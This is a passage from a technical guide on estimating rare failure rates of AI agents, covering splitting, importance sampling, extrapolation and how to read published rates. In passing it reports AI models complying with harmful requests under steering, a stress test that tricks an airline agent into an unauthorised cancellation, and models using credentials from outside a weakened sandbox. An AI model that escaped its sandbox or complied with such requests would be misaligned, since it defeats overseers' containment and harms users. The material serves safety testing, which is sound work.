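Results from an older model are a poor guide to which stage protects the shop. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested security agents on a task that required them to find a piece of information and use it many steps later. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came before it had found the information. It found the information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about how to connect to the services, and in 65.5% when given an irrelevant message of the same length. The same hint made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the information, and finding it no longer reliably predicted success. If the shop changes the model behind its refund agent, it should therefore repeat the tests at every milestone its safety claim relies on, including those where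 the old model always failed.

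## Estimating rare failures by branching runs from intermediate states

Prepared milestone states make a staged test efficient, but an agent may behave differently in them than in states it reached by itself. Multilevel splitting also tests in stages, but it uses states the agent reached by itself. Testers let the agent run normally, save its state whenever it gets closer to the harm, and start new runs from copies of the saved states. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014), researchers introduced the idea in the 1950s to study particle transmission and the shapes of long molecules.

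### How multilevel splitting works

Testers first need a score for how close a run is to the harm. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its refund agent pays out money that the shop doesn't owe, and expects the usual cause to be a mix-up between two customers. The score could be 1 when a search returns two customers with the same name, 2 when the agent opens the wrong customer's order, 3 when it looks up the refund due on that order, and 4 when it pays. The test then goes as follows:

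1. Start N runs from the beginning. Stop each one when its score reaches 1 or the run ends, and save the state of every run that reaches 1.
2. Draw N starting points at random from the saved states, using some of them several times. Continue each copy with fresh randomness until its score reaches 2 or the run ends.
3. Repeat for each higher level. The last level is the harm itself.
4. Multiply the pass fractions.

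If S_k of the N runs reach level k, the estimate after m levels is

(S₁/N) × (S₂/N) × … × (S_m/N)

A run that jumps straight to the harm counts as having passed every level.

Here the testers fix the levels beforehand. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies both this version and an adaptive one to simulated communication networks. In the adaptive version, the levels depend on the scores so far, and typically a fixed share of the most advanced runs survives each round. Cérou and Guyader prove that, with large numbers of runs, the adaptive version is as precise as optimally placed fixed levels.

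### One in a million in six levels

Suppose the true harm rate is one in a million, and the testers find six levels that runs pass 10% of the time each. They use 1,000 continuations per level. If the starting points at every level are independent, the relative error (the standard error divided by the true rate) is about

√[6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)] = 23%

Estimating a harm rate P from n direct runs gives a relative standard error of √[(1 − P)/(nP)], so matching the 23% from splitting would take about 18 million direct runs. Splitting uses 6,000 runs, five-sixths of which start partway through a trajectory.

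For a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all the pass rates are equal, as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes. The exact number matters less, provided there are enough. With 6,000 continuations divided equally among the levels, the same approximation gives:

| Levels | Pass rate at each | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct runs) | 0.0001% | About 1,290% |
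| 3 | 1% | 39% |
| 6 | 10% | 23% |
| 9 | 22% | 22% |
| 20 | 50% | 26% |

These figures are the best case. Cérou and Guyader show that this formula gives the minimum variance for splitting, and that the actual variance is higher whenever a copy's chance of eventually failing depends on the state it started from.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a related method from physical simulations. Weighted Ensemble sampling keeps a fixed number of partial runs, called walkers, with weights that add up to 1. At chosen checkpoints, it groups walkers with similar prospects into bins. It then copies walkers in sparsely filled bins (splitting) and drops some from crowded ones (merging), without changing any bin's total weight.

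Suppose 100 walkers start the same refund task with a weight of 0.01 each. At step 10, two have opened the wrong order. The testers give each bin 50 walkers, so those in the wrong-order bin split its weight of 0.02 and carry 0.0004 each, while those in the other bin split 0.98. If ten walkers from the wrong-order bin later pay the wrong customer and no others cause harm, the estimated harm rate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. A hundred direct runs would probably have included no such payment.

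The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Take a walker with weight w in a bin with total weight W that is to hold n walkers. Each new walker is a copy of this one with probability w/W and has weight W/n. On average, its copies therefore carry a total weight of

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

which is what it had before. Every continuation also comes from the original model, so resampling doesn't change the average result.

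The choice of bins affects precision. Liu and colleagues had a small story-writing model continue a prompt about a girl who finds a cabinet, and estimated how often the story turned toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 responses. In the table, a gain of 2 means direct sampling would need twice as many responses for the same precision.

| How the method grouped the walkers | Gain over direct sampling |
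|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then toxicity score | 2.16 |
| Latest token's activations in layer 3 and the final layer, then toxicity score | 2.02 |
| Latest token's activations in layer 3, then toxicity score | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They helped early in the story, when the text so far contained nothing toxic to score. Using the toxicity score from the start was worse than not branching at all.

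Even the best gain was modest. A single estimate had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, while the true rate was about 1.2 in 100,000. That rate is also uncertain, because it came from only about 13 toxic stories among a million direct samples. The clearest benefit was fewer estimates of zero. The best version returned zero in only about 3% of repetitions, whereas direct sampling with 14,336 responses would find no toxic story about 84% of the time.

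The second experiment estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests. The rate was between 0.25% and 3.8% in the three categories that the main results cover, so these failures were not very rare. Weighted Ensemble sampling came closer to the reference rates than two methods based on importance sampling, which the next section covers. But its estimates varied about as much as estimates from direct sampling would have for disinformation, and somewhat more for hate and harassment. They varied clearly less only for illegal goods, the rarest category, and that comparison rests on five repetitions.

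The weighted samples remain usable if testers later widen the definition of harm, because the samples still represent the original model's output. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the version with layer 4 activations gave estimates within 3% of the reference rates. The importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low, because those methods had targeted the original definition.

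### What changes for an agent with tools

Both experiments involved only text generation. Copying a half-written story is easy because the text is the whole state. The refund agent's state also includes the order database, the payment system, the simulated customer and any programs still running, and each copy needs its own working version of all of them.

The copies must also be able to diverge, so each needs a new random seed, and customer replies and tool errors after the branching point must vary as they would in deployment.

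An agent's runs end at different times, so a walker whose run has ended must keep its weight until the end of the test. If the walker has done irreversible harm, its weight counts towards the harm rate. The step limit has to include the steps before the branching point, or the copies will get more steps than a real run.

Liu and colleagues estimated a separate rate for each prompt. Estimating a rate over deployed use requires starting the first runs from tasks sampled in the same proportions as customers' requests. Branching then copies runs but adds no new tasks. If every harmful run at the end comes from the same three tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how common those three are among real requests.

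Access to the model is another obstacle. The best results used activations, which companies rarely expose for hosted models. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping the walkers with a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, but they haven't tested this.

### Snapshots, rollbacks and forks

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages an agent's files, running programs and remote services together. The system can take a snapshot of their state, roll back to a saved state, or fork a separate branch from a saved state while the original continues. Splitting relies mainly on snapshots and forks.

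Saving and restoring a virtual machine is fast enough for branching runs. *DeltaBox* (2026) lists 0.2 to 2 seconds for a save with Firecracker, a widely used program, and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds for a restore. At the slowest of these speeds, 6,000 saves and restores would take about 4.5 hours of machine time, compared with up to 500 hours for 6,000 five-minute runs.

An incomplete snapshot is a bigger problem, because a copy that starts from one may fail in ways that a real run never would. For example, some coding agents undo their changes with Git, a tool that tracks versions of files. *DeltaBox* points out that this restores the files but not the programs that were using them, so the two no longer match.

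Remote services are harder still, because the testers may not control them. Planarian records how to reverse each change to a remote database, for example by storing the old values of each row the agent edits, and refuses requests it can't reverse. This works for a rollback but not for a fork, because two branches using the same database would interfere with each other. Planarian therefore cuts a forked branch off from a remote service unless the service can create branches itself, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. The simplest setup for the refund test is to run the order database and mock payment and email services inside the snapshotted environment.

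After a rollback, Planarian also adds a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts to the agent's context. Testers must turn this feature off when estimating a failure rate, because it helps the agent avoid repeating a mistake, and a deployed refund agent would have no such warning. Each copy should receive exactly the context that the original run had.

### Rebuilding a state by replay

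Testers who have only logs can try to rebuild a state by rerunning the recorded commands. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding agent that used Qwen3.6-27B. After each command, they compared the new output with the recorded output and checked which files had changed. They masked values expected to differ between runs, such as times and temporary file names, and rejected the whole trajectory at the first remaining mismatch.

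Replay succeeded for 70 of the 94 selected trajectories (74%). Of those 70, 42 matched only when the comparison ignored the order of lines or characters, and the other 28 matched without this further allowance. Most replay failures came from commands that printed random values, and half of the failures occurred by step 17.

Shen and colleagues replaced rejected trajectories with similar ones, which is reasonable in a study of how agents fail but can bias an estimate of the failure rate. If the refund agent is more likely to make mistakes when a payment reference changes between attempts, discarding every run that can't be replayed would remove many of those mistakes from the sample and make the estimate too low. Snapshots taken during the run avoid this problem.

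Testers can check either approach with little compute by starting some copies from step 0 and comparing their success rate with that of ordinary runs. Shen and colleagues did this for five trajectories and found no significant difference.

### Prefix values

The ideal score for splitting would be the probability that a run ends in harm from its current state. Testers can estimate this probability by continuing many copies of the run from that state. Shen and colleagues did the equivalent for success, defining the prefix value V(h_t) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history h_t with its remaining steps. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero.

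They measured such curves for 47 failed trajectories. For each one, they first ran eight continuations at points five or ten steps apart. Where the value fell sharply between two points, they tested steps in between, then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. A curve took 331 continuations on average, including about 55 used only to test the judges described below.

In one run, the value fell from 9 successes in 32 to none in 32 at step 6, when the agent searched for a file. The search was harmless, but at that point the agent settled on the wrong part of the program as the cause of a bug. Three language models that read the transcript placed the first mistake at step 17, and a fourth model placed it at step 49.

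This was typical. The team directly tested 95 different steps marked by the four models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The measured success rate didn't fall at 64 of them (67%), fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by 20 or more at four.

Those results don't mean that two-thirds of the marked steps were correct. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, a real drop of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Some of the marked steps also came after the task was already lost, when the success rate could not fall further. The value compares a step with what the agent usually does at that point, so a mistake that the agent nearly always makes causes no drop.

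Still, the findings are a reason not to ask a language model to read the transcript and score how close a run is to failure. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. *SCARCE* (2026) applies splitting to conversations in which users try to make a model break its rules. It also finds no natural score for closeness, so it learns one from the activations of a safety classifier.

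Measuring prefix values directly does not work for rare harms. If a state leads to harm 0.1% of the time, 32 continuations from it will show no harm 97% of the time.

### When the score misses a route to harm

Splitting works best when runs approach the harm gradually. In 17 of the 47 curves that Shen and colleagues measured, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total fall. Those curves came from ordinary coding failures, but if harms also occur in one step, there may be no intermediate state worth copying.

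Suppose the mix-up between customers occurs in one run in a million, as before, but the refund agent also pays twice after a timeout in one run in 10,000. The score ignores timeouts, so it stays at zero in those runs until the second payment. With 1,000 runs in the first stage, there is a 90% chance that none contains a double payment. The test would then estimate a harm rate of about one in a million, roughly 100 times too low, and the usual formula would give a relative error of 23%. In most of the remaining cases, one run pays twice and passes every level at once, so the estimate is about one in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions.

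Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a correctly implemented splitting procedure is unbiased for any score, but their experiments show that an estimate from a limited number of repetitions can still be far too low. They simulated a particle that can cross between two valleys by an upper or a lower channel, and repeated the splitting procedure six million times with each of three scores. In the hardest case they tabulated, the score was the particle's horizontal position, and 100 of the six million repetitions supplied about three-quarters of the average. Someone who repeated the procedure a few hundred times would usually have got an estimate no more than a quarter of the correct value, with an error bar that was too narrow. Distance from the starting valley was a much better score, with the 100 largest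 results supplying about a tenth of the average.

An unbiased estimate of a failure rate that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true rate, the same limit that applies to e-values. No similar limit applies to how often the estimate is far too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim. A splitting estimate of one in a million therefore doesn't provide an upper confidence bound, whereas a set of direct runs with no failures does.

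Testers can look for missed routes by repeating the test with a different score, since two unbiased estimates should agree if both are precise enough. They should also keep some direct runs. The shop's 3,000 ordinary runs would have a 26% chance of including at least one double payment. Forcing timeouts in separate runs would reveal that route much sooner.

Simple scores cause a problem in the adaptive version because many runs will have the same score. When Bréhier and colleagues removed only one run per round, even if several tied for last place, the estimate in one test was too low by a factor of 86. The correct version removes all the tied runs and adjusts the pass fraction. For an agent with only four score levels, fixed levels are safer than adaptive ones.

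### Copies that share ancestors

The 1,000 continuations at a level are correlated because many start from the same saved state. In the example with six levels, about 100 runs pass each level, so each saved state is continued about ten times. Continuations of a run that already has the wrong order open will tend to fail together. If outcomes from the same saved state have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect at each level after the first is 5.5, as it was for ten runs of one task. The relative error then rises from 23% to about 50%. It can be higher still because different saved states may come from the same earlier run.

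The simplest remedy is to repeat the entire procedure with new first runs and treat each final estimate as a single observation, however many copies went into it. Testers should also report how many of the original runs have descendants among the final harmful runs. If all the harmful runs descend from one original run, testers have found one way for the agent to fail but have little evidence about how common it is. Even the spread between repetitions can be misleading if none of them has found an important route to failure, as the particle simulation shows.

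### Branching to find failures

Some methods branch from snapshots only to find failures. One is DIVERT, from *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026). It saves the full state before each customer message in the airline, retail and telecom tasks of the τ-bench family. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the message whose replacement would most change the agent's behaviour. The model writes three alternatives, and DIVERT continues from the one least similar to the original.

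In one airline conversation, the agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation because the customer couldn't prove they had insurance. DIVERT went back to an earlier point in the conversation and had the customer supply a confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

With 12 trajectories per task, replacing four of the full runs with branches raised the number of failures per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 16.2 and the number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81. Part of the efficiency gain comes from not generating the early turns again. Branching without new customer messages reached 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, but found failures in only 75 tasks. The simulated customer may also have caused some of the failures. In a check on the airline tasks, about a quarter of the replacement messages didn't fit the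 customer's purpose, a slightly smaller share than among the original messages.

Neither figure estimates how often the agent fails in use. DIVERT chooses unusual messages at the points where they matter most, and it has no weights to correct for those choices. If 30% of its branches fail, the rate for real customers could be 1% or 40%. Several branches can also share a mistake made before the branching point, so one error may count as several failures.

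The shop can still use what such a search finds. If a made-up confirmation number leads the refund agent to pay, the testers can run that case many times to measure how often this happens, and check past conversations to see how often customers send made-up numbers. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often the agent fails in this way. The testers can also add the step to the score for their next splitting test.

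## Estimating rare failures by biased sampling and extrapolation

Splitting copies the runs that get closest to harm and leaves the agent's model unchanged. Importance sampling makes harm more common, usually by altering the model, and then corrects the estimate for the change. Extrapolation measures the risk on many tasks and extends the trend among the riskiest ones to a much larger number of tasks.

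### Weighting the runs of an altered model

Suppose the refund agent overpays in 0.1% of runs of some task. The testers build an altered copy of its model that overpays in 20% of runs. They use the copy only to measure the original and never deploy it. If 20 of 100 runs with the copy end in an overpayment, each of them counts as only

0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005

of a failure, because the original model is 200 times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 20 × 0.005 / 100, or 0.1%, with a standard error of a fifth of that. Getting the same precision from direct runs would take about 25,000 of them, and 100 direct runs would contain no overpayment about 90% of the time.

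In practice the testers don't know either rate. But for each trajectory y they can calculate p(y), the probability that the original model produces it, and q(y), the probability that the altered one does. With h(y) equal to 1 for a harmful trajectory and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N altered runs is

(1/N) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the weight. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful trajectory that the original can.

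How precise it is depends on the altered model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the share of the altered model's runs that are harmful. D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different harmful trajectories, and is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is zero, so the relative error is √0.04, or 20%. A good altered model therefore fails often and produces the different harmful trajectories in the same proportions as the original.

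### How weights multiply along a trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's probabilities for its outputs and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment's terms are the same for both models, so they cancel, and the weight of a K-step run is

w = p(G₁)/q(G₁) × p(G₂)/q(G₂) × … × p(G_K)/q(G_K)

where each probability depends on everything earlier in the run. Small differences between the models add up quickly in such a product.

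Suppose that at each step the original model chooses between two harmless actions with equal probability, while the altered one picks the first 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the run's weight by 0.83 if the agent takes the first action and by 1.25 if it takes the second. In 50 steps the altered agent takes the second action about 20 times. A run in which it does so 30 times gets 58 times the weight of a typical run, even though the choice has nothing to do with harm. These differences multiply the average squared weight by about 7.7, so 1,000 runs are about as informative as 130 equally weighted ones. At 500 steps the factor is about 700 million, and the estimate would depend on a handful of runs, sometimes on one. The problem is worse for real agents, because every token in every step contributes its own ratio.

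Forcing payment timeouts, as suggested earlier, avoids much of this because it changes the environment instead of the model. If timeouts affect 0.1% of real runs and half of the test runs, each test run with a timeout gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 1,000 test runs include 100 double payments after timeouts, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or two in 10,000. The weight has only one factor, and the testers don't need access to the model. The method helps only with harms that testers already know how to make more common.

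### Harmful answers to single questions

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful requests that safety-trained models usually refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 random samples.

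The method samples from a steered copy of each model, whose internal activations are shifted to make refusals less likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, it can blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switch to the original partway through the answer. It uses a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

Across five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The team also measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless questions. It reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The savings were largest where the behaviour was rarest.

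The direct samples are too few to check the lowest estimates. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answers, which made up 82% of the requests for one model, Olmo-3-7B. The paper reports one estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

The estimated probability of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a request was worded. The team had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to overstate the difference, but direct sampling also found a large one. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per wording, Phi-4 gave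 at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst rewordings. A precise failure rate for one wording of a refund request may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for the next customer's wording.

All of these experiments used single answers. Angell and colleagues give the product formula for multi-turn conversations in which a simulated user writes the replies, but leave testing it to future work.

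### Events as rare as one in a billion

That method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to find the right steering direction and settings, and these may be unavailable when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues' iterative unalignment instead needs a search signal, a score that rises as harm becomes more likely. It trains a copy of the model to raise this score, with a penalty for moving away from the original. After each round, it strengthens the penalty if the sample weights have become too uneven and relaxes it if they are even enough. The trained copy then supplies the samples to be weighted.

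The team tested it on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could calculate independently. Most were the appearance of a target token somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Direct counting would need around 10¹¹ samples to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. But the model assigns the target token a probability at every position, even when it picks another token, and adding up these probabilities until the target first appears gives an unbiased estimate from each text.

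The method counted as successful if 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, it needed about 1,100 samples to meet this standard, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Training took another 38,400 samples per event, but even including training, the method used about 950 times less compute. With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ was a factor of about 15.

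Training costs more than it saves when an event is fairly common. In this table the event is that three chosen words appear in order in a ten-token text:

| Probability of the event | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computation, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

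The refund agent's limit of one in 10,000 would be close to the break-even point, if its harms behaved like these sequences.

These results probably wouldn't carry over to multi-step agents. For a single token, the model's own probability of that token is an almost ideal search signal, but there is no such signal for "pays the wrong customer". Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that the harm requires, which for the shop could be the call to the payment tool. This works if the signal is high for every route to the harm, even if it is also high for many safe runs. If the signal is low for one route, training can make that route less likely than it was originally, and the penalty can't reverse this. The larger of the two models tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and no test involved tools or more than 50 tokens.

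### How to score an estimator

Average squared relative error, the usual measure for comparing estimators, works badly for rare events. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of 1, while one that is always ten times too high has an error of 81. The first scores far better, even though underestimating the failure rate is the mistake that gets an unsafe agent released. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring error in orders of magnitude and assigning an estimate of zero infinite error.

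Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability P and an estimate E, the penalty is

P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to E

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when E is zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. When ε is negligible, the penalties for being wrong by a factor of ten are:

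| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

For any α the penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the truth, so exaggerating a known risk gains nothing.

The choice of α can change which estimator performs best. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a chosen token would be a small model's top choice on random inputs, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With α at 1.5, their own method, a form of splitting, performed best on two of three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, an older method that tends to overestimate performed best. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that triggered them. A safety team would probably prefer α = 2, but should choose the value before comparing the methods' results.

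All these scores require a known true rate. Testers can therefore use them to choose an estimator on events whose rate they can measure another way, but not to check its estimate for the harm they care about.

### Models behind an interface

Companies rarely let outsiders alter their models, and many interfaces don't return the token probabilities needed to calculate weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only the model's answers. RareTrap uses random numbers and the vocabulary of a small open model to generate 40-token prompts, then applies splitting to them. It keeps the 10% that produced the most severe answers, varies them at random while preserving their original probabilities, and repeats until enough answers cross the threshold.

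RareTrap estimated how often models give extremely long answers or repeat themselves endlessly. For the type of prompt it studied, it estimated that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting would use at least 20,000 tokens 1.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting about 0.03% of the time. These estimates took 1,900 and 3,700 calls, respectively. In four comparisons on open models, the average of five runs fell within the interval estimated by direct sampling. RareTrap does not claim to be accurate for rates too low to check by direct sampling.

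The rates describe these artificial prompts, not real use. When the team generated the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the share of overlong answers was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions. The shop could run the same search with simulated customers, using the amount overpaid to measure severity, but the estimates would apply to real use only to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

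### Extrapolating from the worst tasks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst query will be when people send far more queries than anyone tested. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This is f(x) from the opening section, defined for a query instead of a task.

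The method converts each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n queries, the worst should be near the score that a share 1/n of queries exceeds, which is

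Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting back gives a forecast probability of exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the shop fits this line to 1,000 refund tasks, and the fitted harm probability is one in a million at the edge of the worst 1% and one in 10,000 at the edge of the worst 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third each time tasks become ten times rarer. The worst of a million tasks would then have a logarithm of about −1.2, or a 6.5% chance of harm. If the second fitted value had been one in 100,000 instead, the forecast would be 0.13%, about 50 times lower. A few unusual tasks can change the forecast this much because only ten points determine the line.

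The main tests covered requests for 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. The team used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would produce one fixed harmful answer. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

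Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have typically missed by a factor of more than 1,000. About a third of all forecasts were too low. Errors were much smaller when the probabilities were higher. When the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in them, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

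The shop couldn't use this method on its existing test. Ten harmless runs of a task give an estimated probability of zero, which has no score, so if all 3,000 runs are harmless, there are no scores to fit. The shop would first need a better estimate for each task, perhaps from importance sampling. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods on their reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and the result is little evidence of how well the approach would work on new kinds of request.

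Jones and colleagues likewise tested only larger numbers of queries from the same source. The trend might not hold with a new kind of customer or an attacker who adapts.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered environment | A test environment that the testers control | Ordinary runs | Harms that the change doesn't make more common |
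| Steered model | Model weights, examples of the harm | Tuning, then hundreds of samples per query | Routes to harm that steering makes no more likely |
| Retrained model | Model weights, a search signal | Tens of thousands of training samples per event | Routes that the signal ignores |
| Search over prompts | Answers only | Hundreds to thousands of calls | Failures on prompts unlike the generated ones |
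| Tail extrapolation | Token probabilities or many answers per query | Hundreds of queries or more | Kinds of query missing from the test |

An estimate can look more precise than it is when the sampling misses one of the ways an agent causes harm. Suppose the refund agent overpays in 0.05% of runs because it misreads the policy and in 0.05% because it pays twice. The altered model misreads the policy in 20% of runs but pays twice in only 0.01%. An overpayment from misreading the policy then has a weight of 0.0025, and one from paying twice has a weight of 5.

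In 99% of tests with 100 altered runs, no double payment occurs. The estimate is then about 0.05%, half the true rate, and the calculated relative error is about 20%. In the other 1%, a double payment raises the estimate to about 5%, 50 times the true rate. The real relative error is about 500%, worse than the 316% from 100 direct runs. As with splitting, the estimate is right on average but usually too low, so it provides no upper confidence bound.

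The standard diagnostic is the effective sample size of the weights:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Testers calculate the effective sample size over the harmful runs. It is low when a few runs dominate, so it gives good warning of the problem with long trajectories. In this example, though, the 20 harmful runs have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 20, the maximum, despite the missing route. Checking for one very large weight doesn't reveal the missing route either. The average weight over all runs, including harmless ones, should be close to 1, but a missing route with a probability of 0.05% changes it by only 0.0005. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, weights from observed runs can't certify coverage of harmful trajectories that nobody observed.

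Testers can limit each run's weight by choosing at random, before the run, whether to use the original model or the altered one. With equal chances, the weight becomes p/(½p + ½q), which cannot exceed 2, so no single run can multiply the estimate by 50. Angell and colleagues' blending limits the ratio for each token but not the product. With equal shares, each token's ratio can reach 2, so the product over ten tokens could reach 1,024. With either kind of mixing, the estimate still misses any route to failure that no sampled run took.

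Finding such a route requires the same checks as splitting. One is to build a second altered model from other examples or another signal. This model might make double payments more often and so give a different estimate, but it could also miss the same route. The other check is to use ordinary runs, of which 3,000 independent ones would have a 78% chance of including a double payment if the rate were 0.05%, but only a 0.3% chance if it were one in a million.

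To check an extrapolation, testers can refit the line without the top one or two tasks, or with the 20 highest scores instead of ten, and see how far the forecast moves. They can also set aside whole groups of related tasks and try to predict the worst of them. A stable forecast is reassuring about the tail of the tasks they have, but if none of those tasks involves a payment timeout, every refit will miss the double payments that a timeout can cause.

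## Judging whether a published failure rate holds in deployment

Before the shop has its own test runs, it will probably choose a model based partly on the developer's published failure rates. Developers put many of these in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. The shop needs to check how precisely the test measured a rate and whether its own agent will work under similar conditions.

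### A comparison of three models

In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain an agent. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that there were more than 1,800 scenarios and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 5.1%, but doesn't give the number of runs per scenario.

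Assume 1,800 independent scenarios with one run each. Mythos 5.2 then failed in about 56 of them and Opus 5.5 in about 59, so their order depends on three or four scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scenarios per model.

| Compared with Mythos 5.2 at 3.1% | Scenarios needed per model | Chance that 1,800 per model detect the gap |
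|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 at 3.3% | About 121,000 | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 at 5.1% | About 1,540 | 86% |
| Mythos 5 at 39% | About 20 | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses an exact test because the formula is unreliable for so few scenarios. The drop from 39% is almost certainly real, but a reader should treat Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as tied. The 121,000 figure is uncertain because the published rates are rounded. The unrounded gap could be anywhere from 0.1 points, which would take 486,000 scenarios to detect, to 0.3 points, which would take 54,000.

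A paired comparison would help if both models ran the same scenarios. If half of Mythos 5.2's failures came in scenarios where Opus 5.5 also failed, about 65,000 scenarios would be enough. Readers can make that comparison only if the developer publishes both models' results for each scenario.

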